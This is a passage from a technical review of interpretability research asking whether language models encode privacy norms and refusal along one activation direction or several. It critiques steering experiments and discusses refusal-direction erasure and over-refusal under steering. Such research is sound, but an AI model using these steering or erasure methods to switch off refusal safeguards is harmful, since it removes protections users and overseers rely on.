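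Both steering vectors start from the middle level and lead to opposite ends of the scale. If the levels lie roughly on a line in the layer used for steering too, the two vectors are close to opposites, and most of the benefit comes from choosing the sign of the push for each photograph. One direction may then be nearly enough for control as well, provided that something decides which way to push. That decision is still far from reliable. When the researchers supplied the correct level instead of predicting it, accuracy rose from 54–59% to 65–74%.

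Probes often seem to detect privacy information that models don't act on. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) reports that models linearly encode privacy norms they don't reliably follow. *PrivGate* found a linear signal for privacy sensitivity even in models that were breaking the norm at the time, and uses that signal to make the model stop and reason explicitly about the norm. A system like this needs one direction only to detect privacy sensitivity, and relies on the model's reasoning for the harder question of what to do.

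### What fine-tuning does to the vector

A steering vector may stop working after further training. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 3,000 examples of an office assistant that looks up whatever emails and files it finds useful without asking first. The examples contained no privacy violations, but the models' accuracy on PrivacyLens, a test of whether an assistant shares information appropriately, showed an average relative drop of 70%. Fine-tuning on the same requests with an assistant that asks for permission changed accuracy by less than 1.5%.

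To see what had changed inside Llama-3-8B, they computed a privacy vector before and after the fine-tuning. Each vector was the mean activation for privacy-preserving responses minus the mean for leaking ones, over 50 PrivacyLens scenarios. The two vectors diverged sharply in layers 25–30, and their cosine similarity in the final layer was −0.75. A vector for commonsense reasoning stayed close to its pre-fine-tuning direction in every layer, so fine-tuning hadn't simply disrupted the model's activations in general.

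A cosine of −0.75 means that adding one unit of the old vector would move an activation 0.75 units towards the leaking end of the new one. Continuing to use the old vector in the final layer, where *SALT* steers, might therefore make the fine-tuned model leak more. It is safer to recompute the vector after every round of training.

Goel and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning overwrote privacy norms in the late layers. They may be right, but the final layer also determines the model's next word, and the fine-tuned model now tends to give the leaking answer. The vector could have flipped because the model's answer changed, while earlier layers still held the information needed to tell a violation from a proper disclosure. A probe trained on the fine-tuned model's middle layers would help decide between these explanations. The comparison also pools all 50 scenarios, so it doesn't show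 whether the model's representations of different kinds of violation changed together.

The researchers used the vector to choose training data. They projected examples from a set of emotional conversations onto it, and the lowest-scoring examples tended to show people talking at length about their own feelings while the assistant sympathised. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth before fine-tuning reduced the fall in GPT-4o-mini's PrivacyLens accuracy from 24.3% to 14.9%. The direction is evidently related to something that matters for privacy, although its low end looks as much like emotional closeness as like a broken norm.

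### Steering leaves the information in place

The steering results provide no evidence about completeness, because adding the same vector to every activation leaves violations and harmless cases as far apart as before. A steered model that no longer mentions a diagnosis may still fully represent it.

In *Beyond Output Suppression*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem for models that read images. Earlier methods mostly train a model to give safe answers, but the model can still perceive the private details. Cao and colleagues instead compare each sensitive image with a copy whose private part is masked, use the difference to find the features that carry the private information, and suppress those features before they reach the language model. This substantially reduced leaks in two models when a prefix prompted them to reveal the information. The method is closer to erasure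 than steering is, but it targets the private information itself, and a model needs some access to that information to judge whether sharing it would be wrong.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues' dataset would suit a test of whether one direction captures the whole privacy norm, because its texts cover the sixteen categories of harm in Solove's taxonomy. Researchers could erase the direction for "violates privacy", then train a new probe for each harm to see which violations can still be detected.

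## An experiment that splits privacy by contextual integrity

Haoran Wang, Li Xiong and Kai Shu of Emory University make the most direct case against a single privacy direction. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (April 2026), they computed one direction for each of three parameters of contextual integrity. Models steered with all three leaked far less than models steered with one vector. The researchers concluded that contextual privacy is a "multi-dimensional subspace" and not a single direction. But a single direction produced some of the results that seem to require several.

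### Models, examples and benchmarks

The study used four small chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers generated three sets of examples from templates.

Each of the 500 *judgement pairs* contains one appropriate practice and one inappropriate practice. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression either with a consulting specialist, to plan treatment, or with friends at a dinner party. The researchers added the words "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is" after each practice and recorded the activation at the last token, just before the model gives its verdict.

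The *role-plays* are 200 scenarios, half of which call for keeping a secret and half for sharing information. In one, the model plays Cameron. Alex has told Cameron in confidence about an eating disorder, and a colleague then asks Cameron over lunch why Alex has been away so much.

The three *parameter sets* vary information type, recipient and transmission principle respectively. Each set has 500 examples, made by giving its parameter five values in each of 100 base situations. In one situation from the recipient set, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic illness, and the person who asks about it is a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist.

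All the directions came from these examples, so the researchers used two public benchmarks to test whether they worked elsewhere. One is ConfAIde, which *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced in four tiers of increasing difficulty. Tier 2, the rating task that Zhang, Niu and colleagues also used, has 98 vignettes that combine a type of information, someone who collects it and a purpose. Tier 3 has 270 stories in which one person confides in another, who later has a reason to tell a third. In one story, Emma could comfort Jack, who has a rare blood disease, by telling him that Oliver had it too. Five crowd workers judged each story, and a majority favoured telling the secret in only nine, so a model that never reveals anything would do very well on Tier 3.

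The other benchmark is *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,351 cases are labelled as permitted, prohibited or outside the scope of a given law. They include 2,462 prohibited cases under the EU's data protection regulation, American medical privacy cases and invented cases about the EU AI Act. Li and colleagues designed the benchmark to test whether models can classify cases correctly. Wang, Xiong and Shu instead concentrated on the prohibited practices and measured how often models leaked information, so a model that said nothing would do well here too.

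### One direction reads the verdict well

The researchers tried to read a verdict from activations with a linear probe trained on the judgement pairs, and separately with PCA on the differences between the two members of each pair. On synthetic examples, both methods worked well in the deeper layers. The first principal component reached an AUROC above 0.90, and the probe was perfect at its best layer. The results were very different on ConfAIde's Tier 2 vignettes, which were not used to fit either method.

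| Method | AUROC on ConfAIde Tier 2 |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.43 |
| First three principal components | 0.77 |
| Linear probe trained on synthetic examples | 0.84 |

Five or ten components did slightly worse than three. Wang, Xiong and Shu infer that privacy can't be compressed into a single axis, and say that the probe avoids the problem by learning "a multi-dimensional decision boundary". But their probe is a logistic regression with a yes/no label, so it scores every case along one direction. The best result in the table therefore comes from a single direction, which also generalised from templates to vignettes written by other people. The experiment is evidence against using PCA's first component to find a privacy direction, but it doesn't show that no such direction exists.

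Even the 0.77 might come from one direction. Computing AUROC requires a single score for each case, so the researchers must have combined the three projections, but they don't explain how. If they used a weighted sum, that score is a projection onto one direction in the space spanned by the three components.

The first component may have failed because the researchers removed the difference vector before applying PCA. According to the paper, they subtracted the inappropriate member of each pair from the appropriate one, then subtracted the mean of these differences, which is the difference vector. Suppose that moving from an inappropriate flow to an appropriate one always adds 3 to the first entry of an activation, and that the second entry rises by 1 in half the pairs and falls by 1 in the other half. The differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a mean of (3, 0). Subtracting the mean leaves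 (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (3, 0), the direction that separates the two classes perfectly.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes an even more extreme case, in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. That vector would be ideal for steering, but the differences don't vary, so their first component is undefined. The real data can't be that extreme, since the first component did well on the synthetic examples. Perhaps some pairs differed much more than others along the verdict direction, so the subtraction didn't remove all of the signal.

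Wang, Xiong and Shu based their procedure on *Representation Engineering* (2023), which also applies PCA to differences within pairs and then uses labels to choose the sign. But the order within each pair matters. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested a version with random pairs, so about as many differences point one way as the other. The mean difference is then close to zero, and subtracting it removes very little.

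PCA detects even ordinary concepts rather badly. Wu and colleagues compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models, and most of the concepts were not many-sided in the way privacy is. Difference vectors and linear probes both had an average AUROC of 0.94, against 0.71 for PCA on random pairs and 0.65 for PCA on positive examples alone. A large gap between a probe and a principal component is therefore normal and isn't a sign that a concept has several parts. Comparing the probe with the difference vector of the judgement pairs would have been more informative, but the privacy study doesn't report that comparison.

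The value of 0.43 also depends on the sign chosen for the first component. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, explains that PCA doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite, so researchers have to orient it using labelled examples. The sign that was right for the templates was slightly wrong for ConfAIde, but reversing it would only have raised the value to 0.57, which is still not very useful.

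The probe's perfect score on synthetic examples is weak evidence, because a phrase such as "at a dinner party" reveals the answer. In *AxBench*, a classifier that only counted words reached 0.91 on text written by a language model. The probe's 0.84 on ConfAIde's vignettes is better evidence, since they are harder to solve this way. But a probe could still score fairly well on them by learning that people dislike commercial uses and worry about their social security numbers, without learning which information suits which recipient. *PrivGate* found that a linear signal for privacy risk carried over to unfamiliar data, and *NeuroFilter* (2026) uses the gradual drift of activations towards a violation to catch attacks spread over several turns. The evidence for a readable direction is therefore fairly good, and Wang, Xiong and Shu have added to it.

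### Telling a journalist from a stranger

Second, the researchers argue that models represent the parameters separately. They used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions along which groups differ most relative to the variation within each group. For each parameter, they found a four-dimensional subspace, the largest the method allows for five values, and tested whether a classifier could use it to identify the values of the other two parameters.

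In all four models, accuracy at identifying a parameter's values was 100% in that parameter's own subspace and between 19% and 27% in another parameter's subspace. Guessing would give 20%. So the directions that distinguish a journalist from a stranger are almost useless for distinguishing types of information.

This is good evidence that the models represent the parameters separately, but the test uses labels like "journalist" and "stranger", not labels for whether a flow was appropriate. In the printed example about Jordan's illness, Jordan has given explicit permission to share the information, so all five flows are arguably appropriate. The recipient subspace would still pass the test.

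Li and colleagues' results show that a model can identify who is sending and receiving information and still be poor at judging whether the exchange is permitted. They gave models multiple-choice questions about the sender, recipient and other parameters of legal cases, and accuracy averaged about 90% on easy questions, 80% on medium ones and 60% on hard ones. Mistral-7B got 70% of the medium questions about the AI Act right, but when asked directly, it recognised less than 1% of the permitted AI Act cases as permitted.

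The perfect scores also need a control. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, and each parameter has only 500 examples. With so few examples, one can usually find directions that perfectly separate any five groups, even random ones. The researchers cross-validated the final classifier, but as they describe it, they used all 500 examples to find the subspace. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how much of the perfect accuracy comes from overfitting the subspace. Overfitting would not as easily explain the near-chance accuracy in the other subspaces.

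Another test compared the angles between the parameters' PCA directions with a baseline. The researchers mixed all 1,500 examples, divided them at random into three groups, computed a direction for each group and repeated this 1,000 times. The real directions were less aligned than the random ones, by 6.1 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, 3.7 in Llama-2-7B and 2.1 in Mistral-7B. However, three random samples of the same mixture tend to have nearly the same first component, so the baseline cosine is probably close to 1, and a cosine of 0.5 could be far below it. The paper doesn't report the cosines, so we can't tell whether the three directions are nearly perpendicular or merely different.

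### Steering with one vector and with three

The study's most striking results concern control. For a baseline, the researchers took the probe's direction and added it at five layers. Their own method adds three vectors, one for each parameter:

h′ = h + α(v₁ + v₂ + v₃).

Each v is the first principal component of one parameter set, scaled to length one, and α sets the strength. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each reply leaked the private information.

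In the role-plays, Llama-3.1-8B leaked in 42.5% of cases without steering, 21.5% with one vector and 0.5% with three, at a steering strength of 1. One of the paper's tables lists the last figure as 5.0%, but the relative reduction beside it, 98.8%, matches 0.5%.

The researchers also tried two methods that change the model's weights through training instead of adding a vector as it runs. LoRRA trains the model to imitate shifted activations, and the resulting model leaked in 16.0% of the role-plays. Representation tuning trains the model's activations to align with the probe's direction, and the resulting model leaked in 37.0%. The next table shows leakage on the two benchmarks.

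| Benchmark and model | No steering | One vector, 0.5 | Three vectors, 0.5 | One vector, 1.0 | Three vectors, 1.0 | LoRRA | Representation tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfAIde, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.1% | 47.4% | 2.6% | 21.9% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 8.5% |
| ConfAIde, Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.5% | 39.6% | 33.0% | 39.3% | 15.2% | 40.0% | 28.5% |
| ConfAIde, Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 68.5% | 5.2% | 54.6% | 1.9% | 28.5% | 3.3% |
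| ConfAIde, Llama-2-7B | 23.7% | 58.5% | 27.4% | 76.7% | 43.3% | 15.6% | 37.4% |
| PrivaCI-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B | 18.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 64.7% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| PrivaCI-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 18.7% |
| PrivaCI-Bench, Mistral-7B | 10.7% | 40.0% | 2.4% | 30.7% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| PrivaCI-Bench, Llama-2-7B | 22.5% | 44.0% | 18.7% | 73.3% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 65.3% |

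The three vectors reduced leakage in 14 of 16 comparisons with the unsteered models, while the single vector increased it in 12. The three vectors' two failures were both with Llama-2-7B on ConfAIde, where leakage rose from 23.7% without steering to 27.4% with weaker steering and 43.3% with stronger steering. Only LoRRA reduced leakage in that setting. Llama-2-7B's improvement on PrivaCI-Bench is also doubtful, because the paper's text gives the unsteered rate as 16.7%, and by that figure the three vectors slightly increased leakage.

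The single-vector methods did better than the three vectors in a few other cases. On PrivaCI-Bench, one vector at a strength of 0.5 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's leakage more than three did. On ConfAIde, representation tuning beat the three vectors at that strength in Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

The researchers also added each of the three vectors alone. On ConfAIde at a strength of 0.5, Llama-3.1-8B's leakage rose from 24.1% without steering to 62.6% with the recipient vector, 58.5% with the information-type vector and 53.3% with the transmission-principle vector. Adding all three together reduced it to 2.6%. They conclude that the directions complement one another. In their view, the unsteered model already follows the norm in part, steering along one axis upsets the model's existing balance, and only the full set covers the whole norm.

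### The three vectors make one longer vector

Because the weights in the formula are fixed, the three vectors add up to the same vector for every request. The experiment therefore compares two fixed vectors, the second of which is longer. If the three vectors are perpendicular, their sum has length √3, or about 1.73. If each pair has a cosine of 0.5, the length is √6, or about 2.45.

This matters because long pushes damage the model. Wu and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength made models follow instructions less well with every method they tried. To check for such damage, Wang, Xiong and Shu gave 200 everyday instructions unrelated to privacy to the steered Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5. The push lengths below assume perpendicular directions.

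| Steering | Length of push | Helpfulness | Coherence | Relevance | Leakage on ConfAIde |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.58 | 4.76 | 4.89 | 24.1% |
| One vector, 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.13 | 4.61 | 4.62 | 47.4% |
| Three vectors, 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 2.53 | 1.51 | 2.6% |
| One vector, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 2.40 | 1.28 | 21.9% |
| Three vectors, 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |

With the three vectors at a strength of 0.5, helpfulness fell from 4.58 to 1.04. At 1.0, every score was the lowest possible. A model in that state leaks little because it can hardly say anything. The researchers acknowledge the loss of helpfulness but call it manageable because a strength of 0.5 already reduces leakage to 2.6%. At that strength, however, the model was already useless for ordinary requests. The researchers also suggest adjusting the strength of each vector separately, which might help, but they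 don't test it.

The experiment did include a measure that should detect a broken model, the share of replies that the judge considers appropriate. On the role-plays, this share rose from 57.5% without steering to 90.0% with three vectors at full strength. That is hard to reconcile with the scores for everyday instructions, where the model was incoherent at the same strength. Half of the 200 role-plays call for sharing, so a score of 90% would mean that the steered model replied appropriately in at least 80 of those 100 cases.

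The judge's instructions may explain this result. The only prompt in the paper tells the judge that the assistant "should NOT reveal the private information", whatever the scenario. If the researchers used it for all 200 role-plays, the judge would have counted proper sharing as a leak and evasion as appropriate. Even the unsteered model's 42.5% could then include many harmless replies. Reading a few dozen steered replies would probably show whether this happened.

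Length can't fully explain the lower leakage, though, and the direction of the summed vector also seems to matter. The fairest comparison in the table is between three vectors at 0.5 and one vector at 1.0, because the two pushes are about equally long and did about the same damage to everyday answers. Leakage was 2.6% with three vectors and 21.9% with one. The same comparison favours the three vectors in all four models and on both benchmarks, though only narrowly for Qwen-2.5-7B on PrivaCI-Bench.

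But this only shows that the sum steers better than the probe's direction, which was a weak baseline. In *AxBench*, probe directions averaged a steering score of 0.10 out of 2, compared with 0.24 for difference vectors. Im and Li also found that difference vectors steered a Llama chat model better than classifier directions did on all seven behaviours they tested, including refusal. Goel and colleagues had already built a difference vector from privacy-preserving and leaking replies, so a stronger baseline was available.

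The single pushes also had suspiciously similar effects. At a strength of 0.5, all four vectors (the three parameter directions and the probe's) raised Llama-3.1-8B's leakage on ConfAIde, to between 47% and 63%. Without steering, the model refused to answer in 70% of these stories. Perhaps almost any moderate disturbance makes the model answer in some of the stories where it would have refused, and a somewhat larger one leaves it unable to answer at all. That would explain why each axis alone increases leakage and all three together seem to reduce it, even if the axes don't cover different parts of a norm.

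### Axes that reverse

The researchers used three parameters because they think the data subject and the sender only identify who is involved and don't determine whether a flow is appropriate. Nissenbaum's theory doesn't make this distinction, and changing either can change the verdict, as when Anna's husband, instead of the personnel officer, gives the coworker the news. The researchers also tested a version with all five parameters, for which they generated new examples, extracted all the directions again and repeated the role-plays. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B leaked in 42.5% of these role-plays.

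| Vectors added (strength 1.0) | Leakage, three-parameter version | Leakage, five-parameter version |
|---|---|---|
| Information type only | 23.0% | 50.0% |
| Recipient only | 18.5% | 53.0% |
| Transmission principle only | 27.5% | 49.5% |
| All | 0.5% | 16.0% |

Every axis that had reduced leakage now increased it. Wang, Xiong and Shu say that the additional directions introduced noise. That could explain the last row, but not the first three, because in those runs they added only one vector, which was neither the sender nor the data subject direction. The recipient direction, or how they applied it, must have changed between the two versions.

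One possible explanation is the sign of the components. For the judgement pairs, the researchers could point the first component towards "appropriate". A parameter's values have no such labels. For "recipient", the values are a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger and a journalist, and none of them is a natural positive end. The researchers don't say how they oriented these components. If the choice was arbitrary, "recipient" might push in opposite directions in the two versions. The new examples may also have differed, or the researchers may have steered different layers. In one place they say they ranked layers by the size of the directions for all parameters, which would make the ranking depend on the number of parameters. In another, they say they chose layers by probe accuracy.

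Whichever explanation is right, an axis that reverses when someone extracts it again isn't yet a stable part of how the model represents privacy. Adding the vectors together is also unreliable. Adding all five to Llama-2-7B at full strength raised its leakage on the role-plays from 52% to 88%, and on ConfAIde to 70.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B on ConfAIde, the five vectors eliminated leakage at a strength of 0.5, but at 1.0 leakage was 16.7%.

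### Controls that would decide the matter

The easiest missing control to run is a random vector of the same length as the sum, added at the same layers. Other steering studies have run such checks. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions and a probe trained on shuffled labels had no effect when the steering vector was shorter than the activation. When the vector was longer, one of the random directions disrupted many of the model's refusals, which shows that length alone can sometimes change behavior. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, found little or no effect from random planes in five of six models. If random vectors of length 0.87 also reduced ConfAIde leakage to a few per cent, the result would have little to do with privacy.

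The experiment should also compare the sum with a stronger single vector, such as a difference vector from the judgement pairs, scaled to the same length and tried with both signs. If the sum still performed better, a further test could check whether all three parts contribute, for example by removing one part at a time and lengthening the rest to compensate.

The experiment should also include cases where staying silent is a mistake. PrivaCI-Bench already has about 1,800 cases where sharing the information is permitted. ConfAIde's Tier 4 would be even better, because a model must summarise a meeting for all attendees, leaving out a secret but including an important announcement. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaked the secret or omitted the announcement in 42% of its summaries, despite an instruction to protect privacy. A steered model that could only produce fragments would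 fail this test.

These controls all compare one fixed vector with another, so none of them would show that privacy needs *several* directions. To test this, the researchers could have erased directions as well as adding them. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) proposes a suitable standard, under which a behaviour needs as many dimensions as the smallest subspace that reliably controls it. Adding vectors from the subspace should induce the behaviour, and removing the subspace should suppress it. If a model could still keep secrets after the researchers erased the probe's direction, but not after they erased a larger subspace, that would be evidence for more than one dimension.

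The best test for reading would combine every type of information with every recipient and every principle, and label each combination appropriate or not. The parameter sets change one thing at a time, and the judgement pairs change the recipient and the principle together, so neither can show how a model handles cases like the diagnosis and the salary, where the verdict depends on how the parameters match. A probe that passed on combinations it hadn't seen in training would have found a direction for the verdict itself. If it failed at every layer while separate probes could still read each parameter, the model would represent all the facts of the flow but would not represent the norm along any single direction.

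## Comparative evidence from refusal and harmfulness

Refusal and harmfulness, like privacy, each cover many kinds of case. A chat model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, too vague to answer, or beyond what the model can do. Harmful requests range from employment scams to racial hatred. Researchers have computed a direction for each kind of refusal and each kind of harm, compared the directions, and steered models with them. They haven't yet reported a separate direction for each of Solove's sixteen privacy harms.

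Refusal and harmfulness are both imperfect stand-ins for privacy. Refusal is a behaviour, and its directions might align only because most refusals start with similar words. Harmfulness is closer to a norm, but most requests in harmful-request datasets would be wrong to help with in almost any setting. Whether it is wrong to share a diagnosis depends much more on who receives it.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

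*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether the same direction covers other reasons for refusing. They used 11 categories of request:

- six that raise safety or policy problems, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice
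- two that the model can't fulfil, either because they need an ability it lacks, such as transcribing a recording, or because they treat it as a person ("Why did you hit me?")
- two that are too incomplete or too ambiguous to answer
- one from a test of over-refusal, which sets dangerous requests against harmless ones that sound similar

Each category's direction is a difference vector computed from 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two categories' directions is typically 0.4–0.6, but it ranges from −0.06, for incomplete requests and the over-refusal test, to 0.92, for hate speech and help with crimes. The 55 cosines average 0.55, but the directions form two groups. The average is 0.71 among the seven safety-related directions, 0.64 among the other four, and only 0.42 between the groups.

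Sampling error can't explain these differences. When Joad and colleagues drew new sets of 32 requests from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.97–0.99 with one another. The hate speech figure is slightly inflated because two samples of 32 from a pool of 50 must share at least 14 requests, but the directions for larger categories were just as stable.

An equal-weight average of the 11 directions would represent some kinds of refusal much better than others. The published cosines imply that this average would have a cosine of 0.96 with the direction for general safety concerns, but only 0.60 with the one for incomplete requests and 0.57 with the one from the over-refusal test.

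These numbers also depend on which requests are used for contrast. Ten of the directions share a pool of ordinary requests, which may make them look more alike than they are. The standard refusal direction also mixes two differences, because it compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. A direction computed from refused and answered requests among harmful ones only had a cosine of 0.47 with the standard direction. Among harmless requests only, the cosine was about 0.10. The standard refusal direction may therefore largely represent how harmful the request is.

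Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, checked for a different problem with the contrast class, which is that a shared baseline might itself create the difference between two directions. In the same Gemma model, they found a cosine of 0.25 between a direction for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", using the same neutral questions as the baseline for both. They also trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of refused request directly. The classifier separated them perfectly, and the neutral questions scored about halfway between them.

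This confirms that the two kinds differ, but it can't show how much they share, because a direct comparison cancels their shared component. Neutral questions could score in the middle no matter how large that component was. The study also used only ten requests per category to find its directions. Khindkar and Povarova point out that perfect separation is guaranteed with so few requests, and they therefore rely on steering for their main evidence.

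### Steering with the different directions

Joad and colleagues tested each of their 11 directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. At the strength they used for their main results, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful requests and 93–100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B gave similar results for most directions. The researchers conclude that all the directions act as a single control knob for refusal.

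However, the directions are hard to compare when a model refuses nearly everything, so weaker pushes are more informative. At a strength of 30, Gemma refused 91–99% of harmful requests with every direction, but the number of harmless requests it refused varied a lot between directions. The table shows eight of them.

| Direction | Cosine with the crime direction | Harmless requests refused at strength 30 | At 60 | At 100 | Most common reason for refusing |
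|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 1 | 66% | 100% | 100% | safety (88%) |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 65% | 100% | 100% | safety (72%) |
| Unqualified advice | 0.80 | 82% | 100% | 100% | safety (100%) |
| Over-refusal test | 0.72 | 65% | 96% | 98% | safety (60%) |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.57 | 40% | 71% | 90% | lack of ability (92%) |
| Missing abilities | 0.48 | 38% | 69% | 96% | lack of ability (100%) |
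| Treating the model as a person | 0.41 | 38% | 66% | 97% | lack of ability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 38% | 47% | 88% | unclear request (76%) |

The last four directions have much the same effect as the others but need a stronger push, as we would expect if refusal depended mainly on one shared component. If only the part of a push along the crime direction mattered, pushing by 60 along the last four directions would be like pushing by 24–34 along the crime direction. Pushing by 60 along those four made Gemma refuse 47–71% of harmless requests, and pushing by 30 along the crime direction made it refuse 66%. But the advice direction doesn't fit, because it caused *more* refusals than the crime direction at the same strength. A shared component probably explains much of the effect of steering, but not all of it.

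According to the paper, the model refuses half of the harmless test requests when unsteered, but only 20–29% when steered towards refusal at a strength of 10. The baseline may have been different for this part of the experiment, so comparing directions at the same strength should be safer than comparing them with the unsteered model.

The directions differ more clearly in the reasons the model gives for refusing. For example, the researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. When they steered it along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI without feelings or the ability to act in the world. The direction for incomplete requests made it say that it didn't understand, and the safety directions made it say that theft is illegal or wrong. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Llama and Qwen, the direction for treating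 the model as a person mostly led to refusals on safety grounds.

Khindkar and Povarova measured this effect on wording by counting phrases. They took ten questions about Gemma that it already declined to answer and added the difference vector for harmful requests. Gemma still declined more than 80% of the time, but words about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same length gave at most 2.2. Adding the vector for questions about Gemma to harmful requests had a much smaller effect on wording.

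In another test, amplifying sparse-autoencoder features associated with harmful requests made Gemma refuse some ordinary questions. For example, it declined to explain how to learn Spanish because "Learning a language is a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor." Gemma refused only 8 of 50 questions, but amplifying random features caused no refusals in 150 attempts. The harm-related features evidently influenced both the decision to refuse and the reason given, even when the reason made no sense.

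Joad and colleagues tested whether the directions simply represent what the requests are about. They sorted the requests into 18 subjects and found that every category of refusal covered many of them. They then rewrote requests to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, and computed new directions. Turning safety requests into requests for missing abilities worked well, raising refusals that cited a lack of ability from 6 of 50 to 26. Three of the other five rewrites raised the intended kind of refusal only from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance, and two had no effect. The researchers say the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. This seems plausible, but most of the support comes from one successful rewrite out of six.

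Erasure also revealed differences that steering did not show. After the researchers erased a direction computed from safety cases, Gemma still declined 34–45% of requests in the four non-safety categories. That direction therefore does not fully represent refusal, even though adding it makes the model refuse almost anything.

### A shared core and specialised features

To explain why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. They describe a small set of features that all 11 categories share and a larger set that appear in only one or a few. The latter include features for exact predictions about the future, requests to draw pictures and targeted harassment.

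On this account, each refusal direction combines the same features in different proportions. Steering along any of these directions strengthens the core, which makes the model refuse, while the specialised features affect what it says. Directions built from the ten highest-ranked features in each category also increased refusals, while random sets of features had much weaker effects.

The size of the core is uncertain. The paper reports that 893 features appear in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories at layer 20. But it also reports that two of the categories share only 767 of their top 1,000, so at most 767 can appear in all 11 lists. The core may be even smaller. Khindkar and Povarova used a dictionary of the same size at the same layer and report that only about 91 features are active at a time. If fewer than 1,000 features responded more to the refused requests, the rest of each list would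 be irrelevant features, which could be the same in every category.

The meaning of the shared features is also unclear. A language model labelled one of them "Malware and doxxing requests" when given examples of crimes, but gave it a label about transcribing attached media when given examples of missing abilities. The feature may represent something common to both groups, or the labels may be unreliable. A feature that several privacy harms activated would raise the same question.

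### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, took a different approach. Instead of computing a direction for each category, they used optimisation to search for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They looked for cones of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0,

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one. A cone differs from a subspace because it excludes negative amounts. If b₁ and b₂ both increase refusal, we would expect b₁ + b₂ to do so too, but not −b₁.

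They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In a five-dimensional cone, the average of the basis vectors has a cosine of only 0.45 with each of them, so directions that control the same behaviour can be far apart. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

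A five-dimensional cone of refusal directions doesn't imply five kinds of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the directions for the same target responses, which they acknowledge may limit how distinct the underlying mechanisms are. A cone can also arise when refusal depends on just one score. Suppose that score is the sum of an activation's first two entries. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding either one, or any positive mixture of them, raises the score. Wollschläger and colleagues also tested their directions by erasure, which is a harder test, so this example probably can't account for their whole result.

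Perpendicular directions can also affect each other as the model runs. When the researchers changed activations along one direction, later layers represented a perpendicular one less strongly. They therefore searched for directions that don't affect each other this way and found several, though each additional direction controlled refusal less well. Similarly, a cosine of zero between the surveillance and disclosure directions at one layer wouldn't show that the model processes them independently.

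*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that accounting for 80% of the variation in activations takes substantially more principal components for mistaken refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones. Some of that variation may come from the topics of the requests, so the number of components isn't a count of refusal mechanisms.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

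If refusal depends largely on how harmful a request seems, it matters how many directions a model needs to represent harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides some evidence that refusal and perceived harmfulness are connected. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs in OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Swapping more of the model's moral information had a growing effect on its moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at a single harm direction. In Llama, however, refusal depended on broader moral content.

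Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harm, including weapons, data theft and employment scams. They trained the probes on each layer's attention output in Llama-3.1-8B, which is one of the terms the layer adds to the activation. The probes were about 90% accurate on held-out data. The researchers then measured how many dimensions were needed to represent the 55 probe directions.

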